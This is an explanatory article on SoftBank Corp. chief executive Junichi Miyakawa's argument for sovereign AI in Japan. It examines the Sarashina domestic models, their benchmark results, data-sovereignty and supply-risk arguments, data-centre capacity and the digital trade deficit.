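# Junichi Miyakawa's case for sovereign AI and domestic models in Japan

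## Who is Junichi Miyakawa, and what does he mean by sovereign AI?

Junichi Miyakawa is the president and chief executive of SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecommunications company with about 40 million users. He argues that Japan needs its own AI models and computing power and should not rely only on foreign providers. This aim is commonly called sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, technology and operation stay under a country's own control and laws. His company also sells sovereign AI. It develops Japanese language models, builds data centres in Japan and rents out computing there.

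Miyakawa became chief executive in April 2021, after serving as chief technology officer, and he still writes about networks like an engineer. In his *CEO Message* of 2025, a letter aimed largely at investors, he conceded that SoftBank's mobile network had once been worse than its rivals' and that the company had compensated with lower prices. He attributed the network's recovery to installing the first 5G equipment on the 700 MHz and 1.7 GHz radio bands, where phones connect easily, and then adding the 3.4 and 3.9 GHz bands for capacity. By his account, SoftBank caught up with its competitors while spending less than they did.

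He sees AI as the next network of this kind. The same letter includes a plan to put AI computers at mobile base stations, so that people in Hokkaido and Okinawa get answers as quickly as people in Tokyo. In an undated interview with SoftBank Group, he said that since taking the job he had been telling staff and outsiders that the company must become "indispensable to society".

### Two companies called SoftBank

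SoftBank Corp. is a subsidiary of SoftBank Group, the investment company that Masayoshi Son founded and runs. SoftBank Corp. earns its money from phone contracts, business services, the LINE messaging app and PayPay, a smartphone payment service. SoftBank Group's investments include OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and the chip designer Arm.

The results they announced in November 2026 show how different the two businesses are. On 9 November, SoftBank Corp. reported a record operating profit of ¥642.1 billion for April to September, on revenue of ¥3.8 trillion, according to the Japanese mobile-phone news site ケータイ Watch (*ソフトバンク、上半期は増収増益 通期業績予想を上方修正*, 2026). A day later its parent, SoftBank Group, reported a loss of ¥1.1 trillion for July to September alone, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI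 hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) linked the loss to worries about the group's AI investments.

SoftBank Corp. and its parent sometimes act together, as in the Japanese venture with OpenAI, of which they jointly own half. Even there, Miyakawa distinguished between their spending. He said in February 2025 that the parent would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across the group, while SoftBank Corp. would pay for what it used. Son's promises about American AI projects are not evidence of what Miyakawa thinks Japan should do.

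### Models, chips and clouds

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. A large language model, or LLM, is a foundation model that works mainly with text. Training sets the model's parameters, which are a very long list of numbers. The computer predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly, then repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Inference means running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer each time a user asks for one.

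Both jobs need GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the dominant supplier. An organisation that does not want to buy GPUs can rent them through the cloud, which means using computing and storage in someone else's data centre over a network. In a sovereign cloud, the rented machines stay in one country, and the provider operates them there under that country's laws.

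A domestic data centre does not imply a domestic model, because a country can run inference at home on a model trained abroad. SoftBank plans for the two separately. It said in its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026) that it would use its AI data centres mainly for inference, in services such as security and support for companies developing their own models. SoftBank also has a family of domestic models, meaning models developed in Japan by a Japanese organisation. The family is called Sarashina, and SoftBank describes it as "homegrown".

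### The four conditions

In his 2025 letter, Miyakawa uses "sovereign cloud / sovereign AI" as a single term for a cloud environment, and the AI running in it, where Japan "retains sovereignty over its data, technology, and operations" and the provider supplies the service in accordance with Japanese law. He does not say how much control amounts to sovereignty.

*ソブリンAIの定義とリスクとは* (林, 2026), a post by the Japanese technology blogger Masayuki Hayashi, describes an audit that the research firm Omdia published in October 2026. Omdia read the terms of service, service guarantees and data agreements of 35 sovereign AI providers in 20 countries, and found that 28% of them disclosed no proof of sovereignty. Camille Mendler, a research director at Omdia, pointed out that no body regulates who may call itself a sovereign AI provider. Omdia sorted its findings under four headings close to Miyakawa's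 conditions, so the audit helps show what each condition requires in practice.

The data condition concerns where information is stored and who can read it. Providers in the audit were generally careful about where they stored data, but paid very little attention to data in transit between the customer and the data centre.

Technology covers the model, the software beneath it and the chips beneath that. A strict reading would disqualify nearly every sovereign AI project in the world. *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢* (林, 2026) summarises a count by the market researcher Counterpoint of more than 170 domestic models from 55 countries, excluding the United States and China. Nvidia supplied 92.4% of the chips used to train them, and its American rival AMD supplied 4.1%. SoftBank's sovereign cloud would also fail, because it runs on Oracle Alloy, a platform from the American software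 company Oracle, as Miyakawa explained at a November 2025 briefing (SoftBank, 2025). He must mean something looser, perhaps the ability to keep a system running and to change it without asking a foreign supplier, but he has not spelled out which dependencies he would accept.

Operations means the daily running of the service, including who installs updates, who holds the administrator's passwords, who can switch it off, and what happens when something breaks. Four in five of the contracts Omdia read excluded network resilience from the provider's responsibility, and two thirds of providers offered no compensation for poor performance beyond credit towards future use.

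Miyakawa's legal condition is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that a service comply with Japanese law, and a compliant service can still be subject to foreign law. Omdia's version is more demanding because it also covers whether the customer is protected from foreign surveillance and disclosure orders. Omdia found gaps in that protection, partly because providers often hired subcontractors that did not meet the providers' own compliance standards.

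Local ownership did not guarantee good terms either. 林 reported that providers headquartered in the United States were more open about their contracts than most local sovereign providers.

### A hospital in Japan, a model from America

Suppose a Japanese hospital summarises patient records with an American company's model, which the company runs in a data centre in Osaka. SoftBank could easily be the data centre's landlord. According to SoftBank, Miyakawa said at its February 2025 briefing that he expected hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to bring their own GPUs to its site at Sakai in Osaka Prefecture and serve Japanese customers from there. SoftBank's *Keywords Explained* (2025) names healthcare, along with defence and education, as a field where many people consider domestic control essential.

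The arrangement partly meets the data condition. The records are stored in Osaka, but the hospital's control over them depends on its contract, which determines whether the provider keeps what doctors type in, which of the provider's staff can read it, and whether copies go abroad for backup or technical support.

The arrangement fails on technology because the American company owns the model's parameters. The hospital cannot inspect or alter them, or keep them if the company withdraws the model. The arrangement also fails on operations because the provider's engineers update the service and can suspend it. SoftBank would supply land, buildings and electricity, but that would give it no say over the model.

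The legal answer depends on how sovereignty is defined. The arrangement satisfies Miyakawa's wording because the provider has to follow Japanese rules on medical data. Omdia's stricter test is a problem for the hospital because the provider is still an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use legal process to make an American provider hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad.

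If SoftBank instead runs the service on its own sovereign cloud, the operator is Japanese. If the hospital also switches to Sarashina, the model is Japanese too, although it still runs on Oracle's platform. The hospital could also do without a Japanese model by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, on its own machines on site. The data would never leave the building, the hospital's staff would operate the system, and no foreign provider would hold records that a foreign court could demand. Only the technology condition would remain in doubt, and only in part, because the hospital could keep and modify its copy of the model. So the definition does not by itself show that Japan must train its own models, but Miyakawa has offered several other reasons.

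### A public need and a product

In the 2025 letter, Miyakawa wrote that sovereign cloud and AI have great social significance and are also "a very promising business opportunity for us". He described demand from government agencies, universities, research institutions and companies that want to keep sensitive information in a secure Japanese cloud and use AI on it. He acknowledged that foreign companies already dominate cloud services and generative AI in Japan, and that some investors may wonder whether SoftBank can compete. He answered that SoftBank is a Japanese company, is securing sites and electricity for its data centres, and is developing one of the largest Japanese-made language models.

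SoftBank forecast that revenue from its cloud and AI business would grow by about ¥174 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2027. Asked in August 2026 what would produce that growth, the company pointed to AI infrastructure, such as data centres and computing under contract. Sovereign cloud was not a material part of the figure, and SoftBank described it as a possible extra. Miyakawa has a commercial reason to persuade customers that they need sovereignty, since few of the expected sales depend on it yet.

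### How his position developed

SoftBank's first step was to set up SB Intuitions, the subsidiary that builds Sarashina, in 2023 to develop models for the Japanese language and for customers in Japan. McKay reported in *SoftBank is Building a Premier AI Research Lab for Japan* that the subsidiary began with a little over $1 million and with Hironobu Tamba as president. SB Intuitions already planned to keep and manage its data only in centres in Japan.

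After SoftBank announced its partnership with OpenAI on 3 February 2025, so many people asked where the company now stood on AI that Miyakawa addressed the question at the results briefing a week later. He said SoftBank would create its own Japanese models while also working with Microsoft and offering Google's Gemini to customers. He has kept to this position, and has never used "sovereign AI" to mean excluding foreign models.

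The four-part definition came later that year, and products followed. In November 2025 he announced that companies could connect to a smaller Sarashina model from November 28 and that the sovereign cloud would open in April 2026. Before the cloud opened, he said he wanted "a sovereign cloud that can compete with overseas operators", according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank delivers record revenue, maps telco strategy beyond traditional services*.

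By the briefing of 4 August 2026, the argument had shifted from language to manufacturing. A questioner asked about government support for physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world, for example by controlling robots. The company replied that Japan needs a platform of domestic models and data centres to use its manufacturers' know-how at home. It also promised to provide staff to Noetra, the company developing a domestic foundation model with state support.

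Miyakawa wants Japan to depend less on foreign computing, but he is also preparing to sell computing abroad. *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan* (Chiang, 2026) reported in July that SoftBank Corp. and its parent were setting up an American company, SB Neo, to rent out AI computing from fiscal 2027. Then the Democrats won the midterm elections while opposition to new data centres was growing. At a results briefing on 9 November, Miyakawa told investors that the changes in America would not be especially favourable to SoftBank and that it might start in other countries first, according to a Chinese business news report, *软银公司为美国AI数据中心市场可能降温做准备，或转向其他市场寻求增长* (界面新闻, 2026).

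### Who is speaking, and to whom

Nearly all English sources for Miyakawa's views come from his own company or through an interpreter, and he is usually addressing investors or customers. The 2025 letter is the most reliable of them because he wrote it in the first person and signed it. SoftBank's news editors choose what to quote in their summaries of his briefings, and they posted the summary of the 10 February 2025 briefing three weeks later.

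Transcripts are fuller and rougher. AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Call* is a transcript of a SoftBank Corp. briefing, filed under its parent company's name. Some Japanese remains in the English text, and the opening announcement gives the fiscal year as 2026, while SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026) gives it as 2025. Translation also makes the press reports less precise. In the Chinese account of Miyakawa's November remarks, he might begin in other countries. In البيان's *«سوفت بنك» تدرس تحويل استثمارات مراكز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى أسواق بديلة* (2026), an Arabic report that cites Bloomberg, he might give other markets a larger share of the investment. The report's opening line attributes the plan to SoftBank Group.

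SoftBank's question-and-answer summary for August 2026 lists two speakers, Miyakawa and the chief financial officer, Osamu Akiyama, but leaves the answers unattributed, including one that begins "I personally consider". The statement that Japan needs domestic models together with domestic data centres is among these answers, so it is certainly SoftBank's position but only probably in Miyakawa's own words.

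## Why does he say Japan needs its own models?

Miyakawa and his colleagues argue that foreign models fit Japanese language and customs poorly, and that Japan holds valuable data no foreign model has seen. They also want sensitive data to stay in the country, and they worry that a foreign supplier could cut off access. Miyakawa usually makes these points in a sentence or two. Most of the detail comes from Hironobu Tamba, who ran SB Intuitions until 20 February 2026, according to the company's *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026).

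### Language and culture

Miyakawa gives his own version of the language argument briefly in the undated interview in SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Corp*. If AI becomes a crucial part of social infrastructure, he said, "we need to develop homegrown AI that's suited for Japanese culture and language". He expected an AI that understood Japanese customs to attract more users, and hoped it would reduce what Japan pays abroad for digital services. His argument is mostly a prediction about what customers will like, and he did not say that foreign models get Japanese wrong.

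Tamba made this argument in SoftBank's *Laying the foundation for the next leap by building a Japanese-based LLM*, an interview he gave while his team was still building its largest model. He reasoned that a language model absorbs the structure of its training text along with the facts. Foreign developers train on English, so their models' Japanese can read like a translation and their answers can carry foreign assumptions. He imagined a travel assistant that books a hotel and then tells customers to tour the sights in their own cars, although trains and tour buses are more common in Japan.

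Tamba's banking example is odder because the mistake would appear in English, where foreign models should be at their best. The Japanese term for a dormant account contains the character for "sleep", and he warned that a bank could lose customers' trust if a model called it a "sleeping account".

He made a better point in SoftBank's October 2025 interview, *Sovereign AI as a growth driver*. Countries disagree about what an AI should refuse to say and interpret copyright differently. A foreign model could write flawless Japanese and still follow rules its developer chose for another country.

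Researchers outside SoftBank share some of these worries. Ohtake (2025), in *Research and development of large language models*, warned that Japanese makes up only a small proportion of foreign models' training data, and that wide use of these models could erode Japan's cultural uniqueness. Ohtake works at NICT, a national research institute that is developing its own Japanese models. However, a foreign developer's collection may be so large that the Japanese part exceeds everything a domestic developer has gathered, so the proportion alone does not show which model can provide more information about Japan.

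### What SB Intuitions has built

SB Intuitions (2024) released its first Sarashina2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, in June 2024. A 70-billion-parameter version followed in August. In November the company used what it had learned from that version to release a 400-billion-parameter model for researchers. That model is a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. SB Intuitions (2024) reported top scores on several Japanese tests that it ran itself. By March 2025 it had completed a Sarashina model with 460 billion parameters.

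Tamba calls the 460-billion-parameter model a "teacher". It is too slow and expensive for everyday office work, so engineers use it to generate examples for training a smaller "student", the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini. This technique is called distillation. Tamba planned to combine several models of that size, each with a different speciality, into the next teacher, and eventually to reach a trillion parameters.

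In June 2025, SoftBank began testing Sarashina mini with about 20,000 of its employees (SoftBank, 2025). They already used ChatGPT and Gemini at work, and Tamba said their first feedback was "tough". His team then updated the model almost every week, and he said satisfaction rose steadily.

A newer generation, Sarashina3, went on free public trial on 13 October 2026. *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも* (林裕也, 2026) lists six models, including a general writing model, a Japanese–English translator and a tool for checking whether text is safe. SB Intuitions says its tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads and writes, uses half as many pieces as American models do for the same Japanese text. Because a model writes its answer one piece at a time, this should make Sarashina3 cheaper to run in Japanese, but it would not make the answers more accurate.

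### How good is its Japanese?

The most useful public comparison is old and covers only very small models. SB Intuitions released its Sarashina2.2 models in March 2025, and *sarashina2.2-3b-instruct-v0.1* lists their scores beside those of similar models. These include scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations on subjects such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Another AI model grades the answers out of 10.

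| Model | Origin | Parameters (billions) | Japanese MT-Bench | English MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2-1B | Trained from scratch in Japan | 1.4 | 5.09 | 6.46 |
| llm-jp-3-1.8b | Trained from scratch in Japan | 1.8 | 4.62 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General model from Alibaba, China | 1.5 | 4.06 | 6.99 |
| TinySwallow-1.5B | Qwen2.5, adapted by Sakana AI, Japan | 1.5 | 5.24 | 6.31 |
| Gemma 2 2B JPN | Google's model, adapted by Google | 2.6 | 5.19 | 7.56 |

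Sarashina beat the unmodified Qwen by about a point in Japanese and trailed it by half a point in English. Training for Japanese evidently helped, but Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, got the same benefit by adapting Qwen, and its model scored slightly higher in Japanese than Sarashina. On a second Japanese test, ELYZA-tasks-100, SB Intuitions' *sarashina2.2-3b-instruct-v0.1* reports a score of 2.88 for Sarashina and 2.81 for the adapted Qwen. Tamba had said that when Japanese companies give foreign models extra Japanese training, "the same issues remain". His own company's figures suggest that, at this size at least, the extra training closes most of the measurable gap.

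Some scores on "Japanese" tests have little to do with Japan. PromptLayer, an American software vendor, reported in a summary of the developer's description that the three-billion-parameter Sarashina2.2 outperformed the much larger Sarashina2-70B on some Japanese tasks. PromptLayer credits the model's three-phase training for its strength in mathematics and coding. One of the tests it cites, JHumanEval, is a Japanese translation of an English programming test, so a model can do well on it by being good at programming and merely competent at Japanese. PromptLayer is a weak source, and the two models differ in generation as well as training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Japanese text.

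The leaderboard of the Swallow Project, a Japanese research effort that builds models and tests other people's, has separate tests for knowledge specific to Japan and for translation between Japanese and English, alongside science, mathematics and programming questions written in Japanese. A domestic model should have its advantage in the tests of Japanese knowledge and translation. In May 2026 the project added GPT-5.4 and other recent foreign models, but the only Sarashina models it lists are from 2024 and early 2025. It does not list Sarashina mini, for which SoftBank promised "high Japanese-language performance" at launch without giving a score. A company that wants to know whether Sarashina beats a current foreign model on its own documents will have to run the comparison itself.

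SoftBank made the switch in its own AI model for running its mobile network. It had built the model on top of general-purpose language models, then moved it to Sarashina, citing licensing, compliance and the difficulty that models trained mainly on English had with Japanese nuance (SoftBank, 2025). The new version predicted network quality at a Tokyo fireworks festival with over 90% accuracy. SoftBank did not publish the old version's accuracy on the same task, and forecasting radio traffic is a poor test of a model's Japanese.

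### What SoftBank concedes

At Miyakawa's briefing in February 2026, a questioner asked about the government's plan for domestic foundation models. SoftBank supported the plan, saying that current domestic models "lack competitiveness compared to overseas models". Miyakawa and his finance chief, Kazuhiko Fujihara, were both answering questions, and SoftBank did not record which of them said this.

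SoftBank had already built its sales strategy around the gap. According to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025), it planned to use models such as OpenAI's for tasks needing "academic-level intelligence" and its own for narrower work such as call-centre enquiries. That is a sensible way to sell a weaker model. If Japan lost access to OpenAI's models, however, Sarashina could not yet replace them on the hardest work, though it could keep the call centres running.

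In *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), an interpreted transcript of the same briefing, an unnamed executive insisted that SoftBank's technology was "not inferior at all" and blamed its lag on a shortage of time, money and engineers. Reaching a trillion parameters on the existing machines would take years. The executive also hoped that every developer would eventually run short of training data, which would give latecomers a chance to catch up. This makes Japan's unpublished data much more important to SoftBank's plans.

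### Data that is not on the web

Developers train foundation models largely on public text. In the February 2026 answer, SoftBank said that much important Japanese data never appears on the web, and that developers need a way to use it if domestic models are to compete. Training on such data could give a model information that no foreign competitor has. SoftBank has some of this data itself. Tamba pointed to the Japanese text that the group's search service, Yahoo! JAPAN, had accumulated over the years. He said that it contained no personal information, that the rights were already cleared, and that a newcomer would need several years to collect as much.

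By August 2026 SoftBank was applying the argument to manufacturing know-how that it wanted Japan to use at home. This might include how hard a robot should grip a part, or which vibration comes before a breakdown. Much of it exists only in machine logs and the habits of experienced workers, so a model cannot learn it from the web.

Some manufacturers are willing to share data. 蕃新聞's *日本三大機器人巨頭聯手 打造國產模型拚數據主權* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Nikkei Business, described Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Fanuc and Yaskawa Electric preparing a joint dataset for a model that combines vision, touch, language and movement. The three are rivals in industrial robots, where Japanese companies hold about 70% of the world market. Their cooperation supports SoftBank's argument better than any language test does, because foreign developers would struggle to collect the same data.

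But this does not mean Japan must train the underlying model. A manufacturer can take a finished model, continue training it on private data and keep the result to itself. SoftBank built its network model this way before the switch, adding the company's own data to a general-purpose model. Training from scratch would have an advantage if the private data were so extensive, or so unlike text, that starting from a foreign model would help little. This might be true of data about touch and movement, and SoftBank's case would be stronger if it argued this directly.

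### Keeping sensitive data in Japan

Tamba warned in 2025 that companies using foreign models could unintentionally send confidential information abroad. In May 2026 SoftBank said that worries about cross-border data transfer were increasing demand for "sovereign" features, especially from companies (*Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025*, 2026). Five executives were present at the briefing, so Miyakawa may not have given this answer.

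SoftBank responded to concern about data crossing borders by working with an American company. It cited the concern as the background to its collaboration with Microsoft Japan, to which it could immediately offer computing in Japan. This arrangement may be enough for many customers, and a model's country of origin has no effect on where the data goes.

SoftBank (2026) announced in April that it would also offer Sarashina, a domestic model, on its sovereign cloud from June, for companies and local governments with highly confidential data. But using a domestic model does not guarantee confidentiality. 林裕也 reported that users of the free Sarashina3 trial log in with a Google account, and that SB Intuitions may use their data to improve its services. Such terms are normal for a free trial.

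SoftBank's plans for sensitive data are also inconsistent. Tamba's rule assigns general text to foreign models and confidential text to Sarashina, while the November 2025 rule assigns hard tasks to OpenAI and simple ones to Sarashina. The rules conflict when work is both confidential and hard, such as a bank's fraud investigation or a drug company's unpublished research. This is a practical problem because SB Intuitions is developing specialised models with Mizuho Financial Group and Chugai Pharmaceutical. Customers who insist on Sarashina for such work may have to accept worse answers.

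### A factory that stops

One of Tamba's examples is a factory whose production line depends on a foreign AI. If a foreign government changed its laws or relations between countries deteriorated, the supplier could restrict access, and the line would stop.

SoftBank used similar reasoning at the briefing with five executives in May 2026 to explain why it was entering the battery business. It said that lithium-ion batteries depend on raw materials from abroad, which makes a major change in the supply chain a risk, so it preferred a design that it could make from domestic materials. The comparison works for a model that a company uses over the internet, since the supplier can stop the service at any time. It works less well for a model that the company has downloaded, because the company can keep using its copy without further supplies, while a battery factory needs new lithium every week.

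A month later, an American order showed how quickly a service can disappear. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers, three days after Fable 5's public release. The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reported that the US government had barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reported that the order came from the commerce department and applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic believed that officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026).

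Japan's alliance with the United States did not exempt it from the export ban. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked Washington for an explanation, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). The ban was still in force on 27 June, when Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reported that Sakana AI was offering an alternative. By the end of June, OpenAI had also restricted a new model after a US government cybersecurity review, according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

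So the risk Tamba described is real, and a friendly government can cause it. The damage in his example is harder to find here, because few factories could have come to depend on a model in three days, and a careful manufacturer would not run a production line on an untested one. The Japanese users who lost most were probably those who wanted the most advanced capabilities, and SoftBank itself uses foreign models for that kind of work.

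### Adapting a foreign model

Japan could also take an open-weight model from abroad, train it further on Japanese text and run it on machines in Japan. The Swallow Project has done this with models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. In February 2026 it released Japanese versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.

As with the hospital, this would satisfy the data-sovereignty argument almost completely. It would also answer most of the argument about unpublished data, since a factory could train its own copy on private records without showing them to anyone. The language argument is more evenly balanced. The small-model scores support adaptation, and developers can change a model's rules about what to refuse. But an adapted model usually keeps its original tokenizer, so it may remain slower and more expensive to use in Japanese. Its Japanese owner may also never learn exactly what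 the foreign developer trained it on, and Tamba counts control over the training data as part of sovereignty.

The alternative would address the immediate risk to economic security, but not a later one. A foreign supplier cannot switch off a copy that runs in an Osaka factory, so Tamba's production line would keep moving. But the supplier could stop publishing new models or attach stricter licences to them. Tamba raised this danger when he explained why his team had built its own teacher. He said developers who rely on foreign teachers could suddenly lose their freedom to make new students. Japan would still have the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall behind as foreign ones improved.

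That is a good reason to keep some people in Japan who know how to train a large model from scratch. But Japan could maintain that skill and still use adapted foreign models for most everyday work, including in hospitals and factories.

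## Why does he want computing power in Japan, and how independent is what SoftBank builds?

Sarashina and an adapted foreign model both need GPUs, and Miyakawa wants many more of them in Japan. When he announced a new GPU cloud in May 2026, he said that "the source of competitiveness is expanding beyond AI itself" to include computing power and the software that operates it, according to SoftBank (2026). At his November 2025 briefing, SoftBank called computing resources "a core element of national strength in the next generation" and described Japan's AI computing infrastructure as underdeveloped, partly because of problems with electric power.

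Neither statement explains why the computers have to be in Japan. A Japanese drug company can rent GPUs in Oregon, and a researcher who waits an hour for a result will not notice a slightly longer network delay. Location matters more when a robot needs an answer at once, or when the law or a contract forbids sending the data abroad. A SoftBank spokesperson described the new cloud to Tomás, in *SoftBank targets sovereign AI demand in Japan*, as "particularly well suited for customers facing restrictions on transferring data overseas". Customers with these restrictions make up a small part of the economy.

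The national argument is stronger if GPUs become scarce. A foreign cloud company might then serve its own country's customers first, or its government might require it to. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 covered models, not rented computers, but a government that can restrict access to models can probably restrict access to computers too.

Computing in Japan can also come from SoftBank's competitors. KDDI, a telecommunications company, opened a separate data centre in Sakai on 22 January 2026 and offers Google's Gemini from it (KDDI's *Osaka Sakai Data Center Commences Operations on January 22* (2026)). NTT's president, Akira Shimada, complained that people wrongly thought his company was not building AI infrastructure, and said his group had far more capacity than SoftBank, according to FACTA's *＜インサイド＞ 孫正義SBGにボロ負け／「株価低迷」島田NTT歯ぎしり* (2026).

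### Electricity

In slides for Japan's communications ministry, SoftBank estimated that an early internet data centre needs 2 to 15 megawatts of power, a large cloud company's site 25 to 50, and an AI data centre up to about 1,000. Japan's data centres are concentrated around Tokyo and Osaka. SoftBank wants to spread them out and use renewable power, so it chose Tomakomai, a port city on the northern island of Hokkaido, for one of its two large sites.

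Spreading data centres across Japan helps only if computing jobs can move between regions. SoftBank, the University of Tokyo, the power company TEPCO, Fujitsu and eight other organisations have been testing this since August 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *AI時代のデータセンター地域分散を実現へ、IT、電気、大学など12組織が共同実証* (2026). SoftBank's battery business, which SoftBank (2026) presented as a response to AI's growing demand for electricity, could also help by storing power until a data centre needs it. But batteries do not generate power, and Japan still makes most of its electricity from imported fuel, so more computing at home would reduce its reliance on foreign computing power while increasing its reliance on foreign fuel.

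### Money leaving the country

Japan has a digital trade deficit, meaning it pays foreign companies much more for cloud services, software licences and online advertising than it earns by selling such services abroad. Tamba, in *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, put the deficit at ¥5.5 trillion for 2023 and feared that fees for foreign AI would increase it. It passed ¥6 trillion in 2024, according to the finance ministry's balance-of-payments data.

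A domestic model would leave most of this deficit in place. Tamba named operating systems and cloud services as things Japan buys from overseas, and Sarashina replaces neither. His argument is about future spending on AI, and only part of that money would stay in Japan.

The digital deficit covers services, so it leaves out imported chips, which are goods. If a company drops its ChatGPT subscription and pays for Sarashina instead, the digital deficit shrinks, but SoftBank's GPU purchases are counted elsewhere in the trade figures. The country's overall saving is therefore smaller than the fall in the digital deficit. These purchases are large. According to Tamba, SoftBank's first big Nvidia system cost about ¥18 billion, and the expansion it announced in May 2024 would cost about ¥150 billion, including the state's contribution to both. He did not say how much of this would go to Nvidia.

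SoftBank's profit target gives a rough idea of what Japan might keep. In August 2026, the company said it wants a gross margin of at least 30% in its cloud and AI business. If it succeeds, at least ¥30 of every ¥100 in sales will remain after the direct costs of the service. The rest will go partly to Japanese costs, such as buildings and engineers, and partly to foreign ones, such as Nvidia's chips and Oracle's software. But a Japanese reseller of OpenAI's products also keeps a share of each sale. The benefit to Japan is the difference between what it keeps in each case, and SoftBank has not published enough to calculate it.

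### How much has SoftBank built?

SoftBank measures its computing power in exaFLOPS, each of which is a billion billion calculations a second. The figure is a maximum that chips rarely sustain in real work, and it is higher when they handle each number less precisely. SoftBank said in May 2026 that it wanted its site at Sakai to reach 110 exaFLOPS, which it equated to 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The comparison is fair, because it works out to 1.1 million billion calculations a second for each chip, close to Nvidia's own rating for the H200 at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training.

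SoftBank had about 10,000 GPUs in November 2025. FACTA reported that a system with 1,224 Nvidia GPUs began running at the end of that year, though SoftBank may already have counted these in the 10,000. Sakai would be much larger, and SoftBank wants Tomakomai to be several times larger than Sakai.

The first building at Tomakomai will be much smaller than that. It will have 50 megawatts and open in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, according to SoftBank's *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI*. Sakai should follow in fiscal 2027 with 140 megawatts. If Tomakomai's chips were as efficient as Sakai's, 50 megawatts would support about 39 exaFLOPS. The whole site is due to exceed 300 megawatts, according to Construct Hokkaido's *SoftBank to Develop Data Center Hub with Over 300 MW Power Capacity*. At 300 megawatts it would have roughly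 twice Sakai's computing power, so reaching "several times" would require better chips or more electricity.

Neither opening deadline had passed by December 2026. In February, a SoftBank employee named Nishizaki said that Tomakomai was "about 60 to 70% complete", counting the design work and the selection of contractors (SoftBank). Spending had been slow. At an investor briefing, a questioner pointed out that SoftBank expected to invest ¥7.0 billion in AI data centres in fiscal 2025, with ¥0.9 billion in the second half (SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing*). Tomakomai's first building alone should cost more than ¥65 billion. SoftBank answered that it would develop the sites in sequence. Large construction bills also often come late. Even so, ¥7.0 billion was a small sum for a year in which the company was calling computing a matter of national strength.

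The remark about national strength came in response to a November 2025 question about South Korea. Nvidia had just announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and several of the country's largest companies. SoftBank called this "a bold policy decision". Many of those chips are newer and faster than the H200, so Sakai at full size would have well under half of the planned Korean capacity.

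American projects are even larger. Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank Group, had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity by September 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025). Its main site, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, more than eight times Sakai's. Chiang reported that the American rental business Miyakawa's company is starting with its parent has a target of 10 gigawatts, about 70 times Sakai's capacity.

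### Who supplies each layer?

An AI service has several layers, and SoftBank's control varies from one to the next.

| Layer | Main suppliers | SoftBank's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Buys and installs them |
| Cloud software | Oracle for the sovereign cloud; SoftBank for the GPU cloud | Develops Infrinia, the GPU cloud's software |
| Daily operation | SoftBank | Runs both clouds from data centres in Japan |
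| Models | SB Intuitions; OpenAI | Develops Sarashina through SB Intuitions |
| Applications | OpenAI; Sierra, another American company | Sells them, adapts them and supports customers |

The chips are the hardest part to replace. SoftBank may start making AI servers, the machines that hold the chips, at Sakai in fiscal 2027, according to Chiang's *SoftBank to build domestic AI server base*. Japan would gain more skill in assembling and repairing the servers, but it would still import the chips, their most valuable component.

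SoftBank's strongest claim to independence is in its cloud software. Its Infrinia system divides a data centre's GPUs among customers, restarts work when a machine fails, and lets customers run a model of their choice without managing the hardware. It uses Kubernetes, an open-source program for running software across many computers, so no foreign company can take back SoftBank's copy of that code. But Infrinia still depends on Nvidia's software to control Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 Miyakawa presented Infrinia as SoftBank's way to compete with foreign cloud companies (SoftBank (2026)). Infrinia was still in beta in August, two months before the GPU cloud was due to open commercially.

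Cloud PF Type A, the sovereign cloud that SoftBank planned to open that April, runs on Oracle's software instead. At the end of June, SoftBank began offering Sarashina on it from a data centre in eastern Japan and planned to add one in western Japan in October, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026).

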